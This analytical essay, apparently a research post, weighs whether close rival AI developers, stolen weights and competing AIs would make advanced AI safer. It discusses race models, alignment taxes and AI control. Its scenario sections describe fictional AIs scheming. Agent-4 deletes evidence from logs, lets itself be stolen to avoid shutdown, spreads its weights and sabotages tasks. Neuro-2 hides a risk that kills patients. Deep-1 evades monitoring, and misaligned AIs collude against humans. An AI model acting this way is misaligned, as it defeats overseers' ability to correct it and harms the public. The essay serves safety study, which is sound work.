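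The first part of this hasn't gone as he expected. More than a year and a half later, several Chinese companies still make good reasoning models and are months behind rather than years. Lambert, who had expected the richer companies to pull away, was surprised by how close the open models stayed. The second part is harder to judge. Epoch AI also thinks that computing power matters most, and that AI speeding up research could widen the capability gap even if the chip gap stays the same.

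*AI 2027* came out less than three months after R1 and took it into account. In its notes, it names DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba as strong projects and uses the fictional DeepCent to stand in for all of them. By early 2027 DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's computing power, which makes it much better supplied than real followers such as MiniMax and Zhipu. After stealing Agent-2, it uses the model to improve how it runs its mix of older and less compatible chips, and within about a month it runs them nearly as efficiently as the Americans run theirs.

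AI 2027 therefore anticipates a close Chinese competitor. But its fictional DeepCent depends on theft to stay close once OpenBrain stops releasing its best models, whereas DeepSeek could learn from a product that OpenAI was selling.

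## Whether close rivals would include a trustworthy AI

Buterin wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. Kokotajlo answered that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, though OpenBrain wrongly thinks it has. Academics or small companies might work out how to align an AI of roughly human level in 2028, but by then OpenBrain's AIs could be hampering them with regulation and distractions. In that world, even a close rival would not help. Buterin's argument therefore depends on whether competition makes a trustworthy AI more or less likely.

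### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is the time, computing power or performance that a developer gives up to make its AI trustworthy. OpenBrain accepts one in the slowdown ending, when it replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which reasons in readable English but speeds up research much less.

Kokotajlo wanted several American companies to be within three months of the frontier and at least one of them to have an aligned AI. He thought the latter was unlikely in a race, because he expected the alignment tax to set a company back by more than three months. If so, any company that remained a close rival probably hadn't done the work needed to align its AI.

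Suppose a company is one month behind OpenBrain and the tax delays it by four months. If OpenBrain has no such delay, the company ends up five months behind. At the speeds OpenBrain reaches by the end of September 2027, the company would lack more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress, compared with about four without the tax.

Kokotajlo's figure of three months is a guess, though, and the tax only puts a company behind if its rivals avoid it. The tax could also shrink if AI speeds up alignment research as much as it speeds up everything else. But then people would have to trust the AI that does the alignment research, or find a way to check its work.

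### More developers, more attempts

The obvious reply is that more developers means more attempts. If n developers each have a chance p of producing an aligned AI, and those chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of building a trustworthy AI, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. A single unhurried developer with a 50% chance would do worse. But if racing cuts each of the five developers' chances to 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 41%, and the single developer does better. A flaw that all five share would reduce that chance further.

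Tom Davidson thought that Buterin's view, if correct, should make people much happier about a world where only one lab solves alignment, because the one aligned AI could protect people even if it isn't the most capable. Kokotajlo thinks the most capable AI has to be aligned at all times. If each of the five developers in the first example is equally likely to lead, the chance that the leading AI is aligned is only 20%, and adding developers doesn't raise it. Buterin and Kokotajlo could therefore agree on every lab's odds and still disagree about whether five labs are safer than one.

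### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled how much care n teams would take in a race to build the first powerful AI if everything depended on that AI. Each team has an ability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

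A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means ability matters much more than cutting corners. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting someone else win, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

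s = µ/(e × n),

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 1/5, and the chance is 80%. Each of five teams is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous.

If every team's ability is public and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ, the second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. That gives the second team a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e) × s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or chooses complete safety if its lead is large enough. With e = 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead. If µ is also 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams, which gives a 67% chance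 of disaster, and 1/6 with five teams, which gives an 83% chance.

This table gives the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1, including the case where teams know only their own ability.

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own ability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
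| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team takes more risks when it knows it is weak, and a leader does too when it knows a rival is close. Less enmity makes the race safer. If e is 0.5 and µ is 1, teams that know nothing are as safe as in the last two columns. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

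The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of µ and e. The model's assumptions also favour a monopoly. With µ and e at 1, a team with no rivals takes every precaution and is certain to succeed. A real developer might take every precaution it knows of and still fail, or might, like OpenBrain, wrongly believe it had succeeded.

The most important assumption here is that the first AI decides everything, which Buterin disputes. Suppose instead that all the AIs arrive close together and one aligned AI is enough to prevent disaster. If the teams kept the safety levels from the first row and their failures were independent, all of them would fail 25% of the time with two teams and 33% with five, rather than 50% and 80%. The teams might also be more careful, because being first would matter less. So the danger of a crowded race looks far smaller if Buterin is right about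 defence, though five teams are still slightly worse than two in this example.

### Three labs a month apart

The rewritten scenario from AI Futures Project describes such a race. Two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, begin 2027 one month behind OpenBrain, and DeepCent is more than six months behind. All three American companies feel they can't slow down without losing to the others, but they neglect safety to different degrees. By the summer, OpenBrain spends 3% of its computing power on safety and Elaris spends 7%.

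NeuroMorph raises its share from 4% to 9% after an accident. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses medication. Neuro-2 removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. The company's logs show that Neuro-2 had identified this risk and didn't tell the engineers.

Elaris faces an alignment tax because it keeps its model's reasoning in text. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their models reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that carry more information than words but that people can't read, and Elaris falls behind even though it has more computing power. It then uses NeuroMorph's research on reading a model's internal activity to train a neuralese model, Elara-3, without the bad behaviour it had seen before. So one company's spending on safety lowers another company's alignment tax, an effect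 the formal model leaves out.

OpenBrain's Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned, as in *AI 2027*. After a memo about it leaks in October, NeuroMorph joins Elaris, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to evaluate each other. The Department of Energy gives isolated copies of each AI the other's complete memories and logs. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to design.

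Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure, correctly, that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 is more intelligent, has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and points out whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour. The human scientists can't tell for certain which AI to believe. The White House decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and shuts it down, while Elara-3 keeps running under strict controls. By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself.

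The evaluation helps in the story, but officials would struggle to use one like it in real life. Readers know that Elara-3 is honest, but the officials might have received much the same confusing report if Agent-4 had been honest and Elara-3 had lied. They need some other reason to trust the evaluator, and in the scenario they get it from months of earlier work by Elaris and from further tests in November.

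The President then moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which spends 20% of the total on alignment and control. Humanity survives, but only after a bargain that leaves three-quarters of space to misaligned AIs.

The scenario's author thinks a close race has three main effects. Companies are more reluctant to slow down, which makes catastrophe more likely. They also release powerful models sooner because they need the money, which probably helps because people see what AI can do and demand more scrutiny. Finally, a close race produces a greater variety of powerful AIs, which raises both the chance that at least one is aligned and the chance that at least one is misaligned.

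He gave the first effect little weight in the story because the OpenBrain of *AI 2027* already spends only 3% on alignment, so a closer race couldn't reduce its efforts by much. He also says that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. The scenario therefore shows how a trustworthy rival could help, but it is weak evidence that one would exist. Kokotajlo found the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he has seen similar things in his group's tabletop exercises. One reader doubted that four deaths in a hospital would change anyone's mind about AI and guessed it would take about 10,000.

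### Defensive tools from a suspect AI

If no rival is trustworthy, people might still ask the leading AI for defences. Abram Demski pointed out that the AI could fail to produce a defence that would block a takeover, or produce a bad version of it. Davidson thought OpenBrain's staff could catch such sabotage, but Kokotajlo doubted it.

Kokotajlo compared the staff's position to the public's towards OpenAI. Many people don't want a few executives and a president to gain unaccountable power through AI. Outside experts could list the ten most useful reforms to OpenAI's governance, and the company might well be doing none of them. That wouldn't convince everyone that it was acting in bad faith, because people don't agree on what it should be doing.

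Lukas Finnveden thought the comparison underestimated the staff's power. He argued that a few charities couldn't force OpenAI to change, but the government and most of civil society together could, and that OpenBrain's employees have that sort of power over their AI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true at a company where everyone distrusts the AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it and worried about China, with only a few suspicious junior staff. So on this point the two sides disagree mainly about how suspicious OpenBrain's management would be.

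Suspicious managers would still have to check whatever the AI gave them. In the same discussion, Thane Ruthenis argued that tools from a superintelligence would be sabotaged even if they came with a mathematical proof, because the superintelligence could exploit bugs in the proof-checking program or mistakes that people reliably make. That seems more worrying for tools that are hard to test. Engineers can test an air filter by measuring what gets through it, but they have no equally simple test for a program that is supposed to detect lies in an AI's reasoning.

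A second AI would help with both problems. It could draw up a better list of defensive projects than human experts could and look for flaws in the leader's designs. But it would have to be free of the leader's faults, so this method still requires a trustworthy rival.

### How the companies behaved in 2026

In the version of the race model where everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic adopted a similar policy. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In August, OpenAI was less than two months behind Anthropic on Epoch AI's index, a gap that may well have been too small to count as significant.

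Both companies nevertheless held back later in the year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Zvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that models in training had shared what amounted to a message board for months before the company noticed. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, another internal model got past its safeguards and onto the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and said this had hurt it competitively. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

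In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and no incident had prompted the delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

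So companies sometimes accept delays for safety when a rival is weeks behind, which counts against the simplest version of Kokotajlo's objection. But these delays are much shorter than the three months or more that he expects alignment to add. Smaller research projects continued at Anthropic and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. Google kept going too, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

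Outsiders also can't check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The blog still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic mentioned one of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors.

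Anthropic's longest delay was in releasing Mythos, which it held back from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", Tech Trenches reports. But a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, so a late release mostly loses it customers and attention. To incur the alignment tax that Kokotajlo has in mind, it would also have to slow down its research.

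A pause doesn't show that the resulting AI will be trustworthy either. UA.News mentions reports that agents from both companies behaved unexpectedly, including by breaking into government websites. That is far from Agent-4's scheming, but having two companies near the front offers little protection if their AIs go wrong in similar ways.

### Slowing down together

AI companies have asked for the race to slow down. On 9 September, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported OpenAI's appeal in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Three days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up, and that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the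 brakes*.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed that agreeing was the easy part. If competitors simply promise each other to slow down, a court might treat them as a cartel, and UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a company that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so companies in several countries should pause under the same conditions, with some way to check that they have.

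According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, with an exception for safety work. A delay that everyone observes doesn't change who is ahead, so it removes the penalty in Kokotajlo's argument. Until there is such a law, Anthropic will wait 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically, that it would take six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks, whereas the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months.

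Amodei also believes competition can improve safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this works to some extent. But he thinks Anthropic's own standards are far too low, and that it encourages other companies to race to superintelligence by racing there itself to set an example.

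### One project or many

Armstrong and colleagues conclude from their model that teams should merge. A single national project would end the race between American companies and could spend more on safety. But it would still be racing China, and it would have only one AI unless it deliberately built several different ones. It would also put a great deal of power in a few hands. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers, warns that rivalry encourages superficial safety measures and that AI may concentrate power on an unprecedented scale. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* defends competition among companies partly because it helps prevent such concentration.

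In the three-lab scenario, the President merges the companies only after the two AIs have evaluated each other, and he must choose whether to put Elaris into OpenBrain or OpenBrain into Elaris. A merger in January would probably have made OpenBrain's model the national one, because it was ahead. Keeping the companies separate until the autumn gave the government a better AI to choose, but it also meant nine months of racing.

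Kokotajlo doesn't want one company or country to dominate either. He would like international coordination to govern the development of superhuman AI, and he says this arrangement would be a single hegemon only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. He thinks it could work even if attackers generally have the advantage over defenders. The arrangement could leave several developers in business and remove much of their reason to cut corners.

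A binding treaty would need the agreement of America and China, the two countries that are racing. Noah Weinberger, a political science student who replied to Kokotajlo, doubted that the United Nations could produce one, because either country can veto anything in the Security Council. He thought agreements between middle powers such as Canada and the European Union were more likely, but those wouldn't bind the leading companies.

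## Stolen weights as a source of rivals

When a leader stops publishing its research and selling its best model, as OpenBrain does in January 2027, its followers have little to learn from, and their quickest way to catch up is to steal the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, puts the reported cost of training at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost, but still needs enough chips to run the model and knowledge of how the network is laid out, which it may be able to work out from the weights.

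If Buterin's argument required only a second AI as good as the leader's, theft could supply one very quickly. Both of AI Futures Project's scenarios include such thefts, but the stolen models don't protect anyone.

### The theft of Agent-2

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026, and Chinese intelligence agencies are already planning to steal a model. They may get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security. China's leaders could steal Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain becoming too well protected.

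In AI 2027, China waits for Agent-2 before stealing OpenBrain's weights. OpenBrain shows the model to American officials in February 2027, and the President adds some security requirements to the company's military contract, but China steals the weights before the requirements can help. Russia also tries to steal them and fails. OpenBrain notices the theft and tells the White House.

For a few weeks DeepCent has the same model as OpenBrain. Then OpenBrain builds Agent-3, and by August DeepCent is two months behind, having lost an average of about a third of a month every month since the theft. In the race ending, it is three months behind by November.

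DeepCent falls behind again mainly because it has half of OpenBrain's computing power, so it can run only half as many copies of the same AI researcher and half as many experiments. The stolen weights also go out of date, since OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day. A second theft would be harder, and DeepCent has less to gain from one when it is only two months behind. Once America has caught the last spy, DeepCent has to train its own models.

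If China really stole an American model's weights, it might fall behind faster than it does in *AI 2027*. In August 2027 of that scenario, American companies have seven times as much AI computing power as China, while 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* (2026) puts America's at roughly 16 times China's.

The US government responds to the theft by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The President also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power to a site cut off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

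### Agent-4 lets itself be stolen

In the AI Futures Project's three-lab scenario, China also steals Agent-2 and turns it into a model called Deep-1. A second theft follows in October 2027, this time with help from the stolen model.

Agent-4 thinks OpenBrain may shut it down. It could try to copy itself to computers elsewhere, but it would have little computing power there, no powerful allies and no excuse if OpenBrain caught it. But it also does much of OpenBrain's security work, and Chinese hackers often try to steal models. It lets the next attempt succeed and hides the evidence of its help, even from the hackers.

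DeepCent has Deep-1 study the copy. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and it secretly makes a deal with Agent-4 and gets many new ideas from it for improving itself. By the end of October the improved model, Deep-2, is nearly as capable as Agent-4. Meanwhile, the President has ordered OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4 without knowing that China has a copy, and America falls behind China for the first time.

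Kokotajlo welcomed this part of the story. He admitted that in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down, and he thought it would be more realistic for Agent-4 to find some way to resist.

### Agent-4 publishes its own weights

DeepCent soon freezes Agent-4 as well, for fear of sabotage, but by then Agent-4 has put copies of itself on computers around the world. On 5 November it publishes its weights in so many places that the American authorities can't remove them all.

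The AI then writes to political leaders in several dozen countries. It claims that America shut it down because it refused to be a tool of American domination, and that governments that run it on their own servers can watch what it does and switch it off whenever they like.

America threatens these governments with sanctions and offers an alternative. Countries that let American inspectors check their datacentres for Agent-4 can share 15% of America's AI computing power and use Elara-3, the aligned model from Elaris Labs. Many accept, but more than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4 because they don't want to depend on America for their AI.

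These governments now have a model close to the frontier on their own machines, but this only superficially resembles what Buterin wants. Every copy has the same goals, and Agent-4 can stop anyone from changing them through further training. If its hosts ask for something that would hurt its plans, it can refuse or do the work badly on purpose.

The AI also secretly helps criminals so that governments will want its help against crime. Some countries let it control the targeting of their drones and missiles, and it hacks military software in others.

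Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world. They settle for a deal because America has far more computing power and will soon make Elara-3 much better than either of them. So Elara-3, the AI that limits the damage, comes from a different company and wasn't copied from Agent-4.

### Two AIs with the same goals

Suppose the leader's model has a 20% chance of being aligned. If a rival trains its own model with an independent 20% chance, there is a 36% chance that at least one of the two is aligned. If the rival steals the leader's model instead, the chance stays at 20%, and in the other 80% of cases there are two misaligned powers instead of one.

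The best reply is that a stolen aligned model would be an aligned rival. With the same numbers, both AIs are aligned 20% of the time if one is a stolen copy, compared with 4% if the companies work independently. Theft therefore looks worse than independent development if one aligned AI is enough to protect everyone, but better if one misaligned AI near the frontier is enough to cause a disaster.

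But the copy has to stay aligned after the theft. In *AI 2027*, the Agent-2 model that China steals is mostly aligned, apart from a tendency to flatter people and repeat OpenBrain's official views, but DeepCent's later models are misaligned. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent suspects the misalignment by January 2028 but can't slow down without falling further behind. It knows even less about alignment than OpenBrain did the previous August, and it picks a quick method that everyone in the room thinks will probably work.

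It also matters whom an honest and obedient model obeys. OpenBrain's rules for its models seem to give the company's leaders the highest authority, and a thief would presumably train the stolen copy to obey the thief instead. The copy might still be useful against a misaligned leading AI, but it wouldn't necessarily protect anyone else.

### Capability without the safeguards

Some safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, are part of the model and are copied with it. The thief can then try to train them away. Other safeguards, such as OpenBrain's safety team and its monitoring of Agent-4, are not copied. In the three-lab scenario, when DeepCent receives Agent-4, Deep-1 gets past the company's monitoring and talks to Agent-4 in private.

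One could reply that OpenBrain's safeguards don't work very well either, and that a thief has more reason than OpenBrain to be suspicious. OpenBrain's managers want to trust Agent-4 because their success depends on it. A foreign government that stole the model might expect a trap and keep it isolated.

A stolen copy would also let outsiders study a secret system. Chinese researchers with a copy of Agent-4 could look for the same warning signs as OpenBrain's safety team, without the company's managers supervising them.

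In the three-lab scenario they do study it, but they rely heavily on Deep-1, which misleads them. Most remain unsure but lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is more deeply aligned than Elara-3. Even if they found proof that it wasn't, publishing the proof might mean admitting the theft, and Washington might not believe them.

Outsiders can also get a copy legally. In the same scenario, Congress responds to the hospital deaths by requiring AI companies to give their weights to the Department of Energy for testing. Officials can then examine a secret model without handing it to a competitor.

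### A shorter lead

In its summary of the scenario, AI Futures Project writes that the theft of Agent-2 adds to the pressure to race by reducing America's lead. When the committee meets in October 2027 to decide about Agent-4, the main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is only two months behind. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends that month training a safer but weaker model, and DeepCent catches up by December. OpenBrain could probably have trained the safer model and stayed ahead if it had still had its old six-month lead.

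OpenBrain might not have used the time that way, though. It devotes very little of its computing power to safety, and a comfortable lead can make a company less willing to stop. In the race ending, China offers major concessions in November in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop when it is winning, and he agrees with them. If a theft had put DeepCent level with OpenBrain, America might have had more reason to negotiate.

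The slowdown ending counts against this reply. The two sides are about level in December, and their diplomats discuss several agreements but reach none, because neither government trusts the other to comply or wants to be seen giving in. China also considers going to war, because it fears that America's larger supply of chips will soon put America far ahead.

### Retaliation

America's first cyberattacks after the theft achieve little. In the slowdown ending, later attacks and DeepCent's precautions against them slow the company by about 25%. OpenBrain also loses some time guarding against Chinese attacks.

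States have long spied on each other without going to war over it, and the immediate response to the theft in *AI 2027* is limited. The theft also prompts America to protect its models better. But retaliation still makes a stolen model less useful for Buterin's purposes, because a rival that has cut its datacentres off from the outside world and expects an attack at any moment would struggle to help other countries guard their networks.

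### How theft compares with the other routes

The leader can also give up its advantage by publishing its methods or weights, and followers can use distillation, training their own models on the leader's answers. In this table, "defenders" are the people who have to protect themselves from whoever gets the model.

| Route | Who gets the model | Whether defenders know | What safeguards come with it | Whether the two AIs are independent |
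|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The thief and anyone it shares with | Often not | Only those trained into the model | No |
| Published research | Nobody, but anyone with enough chips can build a similar one | Yes | Any safety methods the leader also publishes | Partly: separate training, shared methods |
| Distillation | The follower, which gets an imitation | Sometimes | Habits that show in the answers, but no monitoring | Partly: the follower's own base model, but the leader's answers |
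| Open release | Everyone | Yes | Those trained into the model, plus any tools released with it | No, if people run exact copies |

Theft is worse than open release on the first two points. If a company publishes its weights, a hospital or a small country can use them, and everyone knows roughly what an attacker might have. After an undetected theft, a single government has the model, and the rest of the world may plan as if it didn't. But openly released copies are no more independent than stolen ones, and open release is much worse than theft if the model is dangerous in anybody's hands.

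Published research is more useful than stolen weights for producing a trustworthy rival. Elaris used NeuroMorph's research to make Elara-3 safer and still ended up with its own AI. But this route is slower. Even with OpenAI's product to learn from, DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model.

A follower that steals ideas rather than weights still trains its own model, so it isn't limited to the leader's finished one, but it may repeat the leader's mistakes. Ideas are also harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some take only a brief conversation to pass on.

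The leader can close off most of the legitimate ways to catch up by keeping its research and weights private and not selling its best model. In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 only a month after OpenBrain decides to keep it in-house. So theft may be most likely in the situation that worries Buterin, where one company is far ahead and keeps its best AI to itself.

### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report, including government security specialists and staff from leading AI companies. It defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a company could keep out. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, summarises them as follows.

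| Level | Attackers the company can stop | Attackers' budget | Time they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making low-priority attacks | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, terrorists and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Several months |
| SL4 | Intelligence agencies and state-backed groups in ordinary operations | Up to $10 million | About a year |
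| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | Several years |

An operation at SL4, the second-highest level, involves about 100 people, and states carry out more than 100 such operations a year. An operation at SL5, the highest level, involves about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

Dean defines the levels more precisely for his forecast. A company counts as secure against a type of attacker only if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal its best model's weights within two months. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2 in December 2024 and Google might be at SL3. He expected the leading companies to reach SL3 in 2026, which is OpenBrain's level when China begins planning the theft.

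He estimated that going from SL3 to SL5 would take about a year, even with a top-priority government effort. Security professionals he polled at workshops largely agreed that companies would need government help to reach SL5. They also expected a state to steal a leading American model before 2030.

These levels describe human attackers, including people who work for the company. Agent-4 poses a different danger because OpenBrain relies on it for protection. A company could spend enough to stop a foreign intelligence agency and still lose its weights if the AI guarding them let someone steal them.

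### Security and theft in 2026

Nobody has publicly stated which security levels the real companies have reached, so the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, could only estimate them. Work on SL5, the highest level, is at an early stage. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for AI datacentres, reached its first revision in 2026. Given this and Dean's estimate of a year's work, it is unlikely that any company could stop a top-priority operation by a major state.

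The companies seem to take the danger seriously. Anthropic cited the need to protect its weights as one reason for delaying its next training run. In September 2026, Google's security researchers warned that hackers were increasingly targeting AI companies' models and code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

The theft in that headline is distillation. The FBI and two other American agencies accused several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of making it the core of their AI development. Anthropic also accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. China rejected the American accusations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) adds that some of this copying is hard for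 the developers to stop.

The US Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions over distillation. Stealing a leading model's weights would probably bring a stronger response, since the thief would get the model itself rather than an imitation.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a leading AI company's weights, but a careful thief would leave little evidence, and neither the thief nor the victim would have much reason to announce the theft. RAND's 2024 report does identify at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

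## Whether rival AIs would combine against people

A company that trains its own model instead of stealing the leading company's gets an AI with its own history and perhaps its own goals. Even if that AI is misaligned, it could help people by opposing the leading AI. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, however, DeepCent-2 sides with Agent-5 against everyone else. The people who discussed Buterin's essay with Kokotajlo disagreed about how likely such an alliance is.

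### Why they might combine

Lukas Finnveden thinks rival AIs would likely combine against people. Suppose several superintelligences exist and none is aligned. Each wants to use the world's resources in ways people would never agree to, and each risks retraining or shutdown as long as people are in charge. Together they could overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Their goals don't have to match, because two AIs that want different things can both prefer half of everything to the little that people would allow them.

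He also expects the AIs to be able to coordinate, because AIs in use everywhere would probably find some way to communicate. He thinks blocking every opportunity would be extremely hard once they are far smarter than the people watching them. He supports research on AI control, which aims to limit the damage an AI can do even if it is working against its developers, but he expects control to get harder as AIs improve.

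Finnveden's argument works even if the AIs have nothing in common. Abram Demski's point about similar methods and data suggests a greater risk that they would combine against people, because similar training might also give them similar goals, leaving them less to disagree about when dividing the gains.

### Informing on the others

A commenter called GideonF argued that if three misaligned AIs take over together, each can expect about a third of all future resources, so one of them might do better by offering to help people defeat the other two in exchange for, say, 80%. Tom Davidson similarly asked why AIs would only make deals with each other, since a single AI that sided with humans could inform on the rest.

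Thane Ruthenis replied that people can't make a real deal with a superintelligence because they can't verify or enforce it, and that the AI would betray them as soon as it no longer needed them. The objection is strong if the AI that informs on the others could defeat humanity by itself. It is weaker if that AI needed the others to win, because it would have just exposed them, and people would keep whatever evidence it had handed over.

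The informer also has to trust people. Davidson thought people had an advantage here, because they can make promises through legal institutions that they are committed to upholding. AIs plotting a takeover are planning to lie and break the law, which gives them less reason to believe each other. He compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another after they win. Finnveden answered that the AIs would try to make sure each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, rather than rely on promises. He admitted that a joint takeover would seem meaningfully less likely to him if this proved very difficult.

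Finnveden mainly doubted that people would offer an AI enough. He put the chance below 50% that they would credibly offer it a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Davidson pointed out that only a few people would have to agree to the offer, and that an AI might settle for much less if it valued each additional resource less than the last. Finnveden replied that a few people could hardly give an AI lasting legal rights without a government's backing, though he allowed that an AI with modest wants might be happy with a large Bitcoin wallet.

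People would also have to believe the informer. Finnveden thought that once AIs passed some level of capability, people probably couldn't judge which one was telling the truth, even with a technique such as debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. An AI may know things that people can't check, or give an argument too long and tangled for anyone to find the flaw. Davidson imagined simpler evidence, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy its weights out of the company or had hidden an answer it knew. He conceded that a careful AI might avoid any plot that another AI could easily explain to people, but then it would have fewer plots to choose from.

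### When informing pays

A made-up example shows what the disagreement depends on. Two misaligned AIs, A and B, can each join a plot or inform on the other. All future resources are worth 100. If both join, the plot has a 60% chance of success and they split the gains equally, so joining is worth 30 to each. People promise an informer 20, but the AIs think people are only 50% likely to keep their word, so informing is worth 10. If both inform, they share the reward. An AI that joins the plot while the other informs gets nothing.

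| | B joins the plot | B informs |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins the plot** | A: 30, B: 30 | A: 0, B: 10 |
| **A informs** | A: 10, B: 0 | A: 5, B: 5 |

A should join if it is sure that B will join, and inform first if it is sure that B will inform. With these numbers, A does better by joining whenever it thinks B is more than 20% likely to join, so the AIs wouldn't have to trust each other much.

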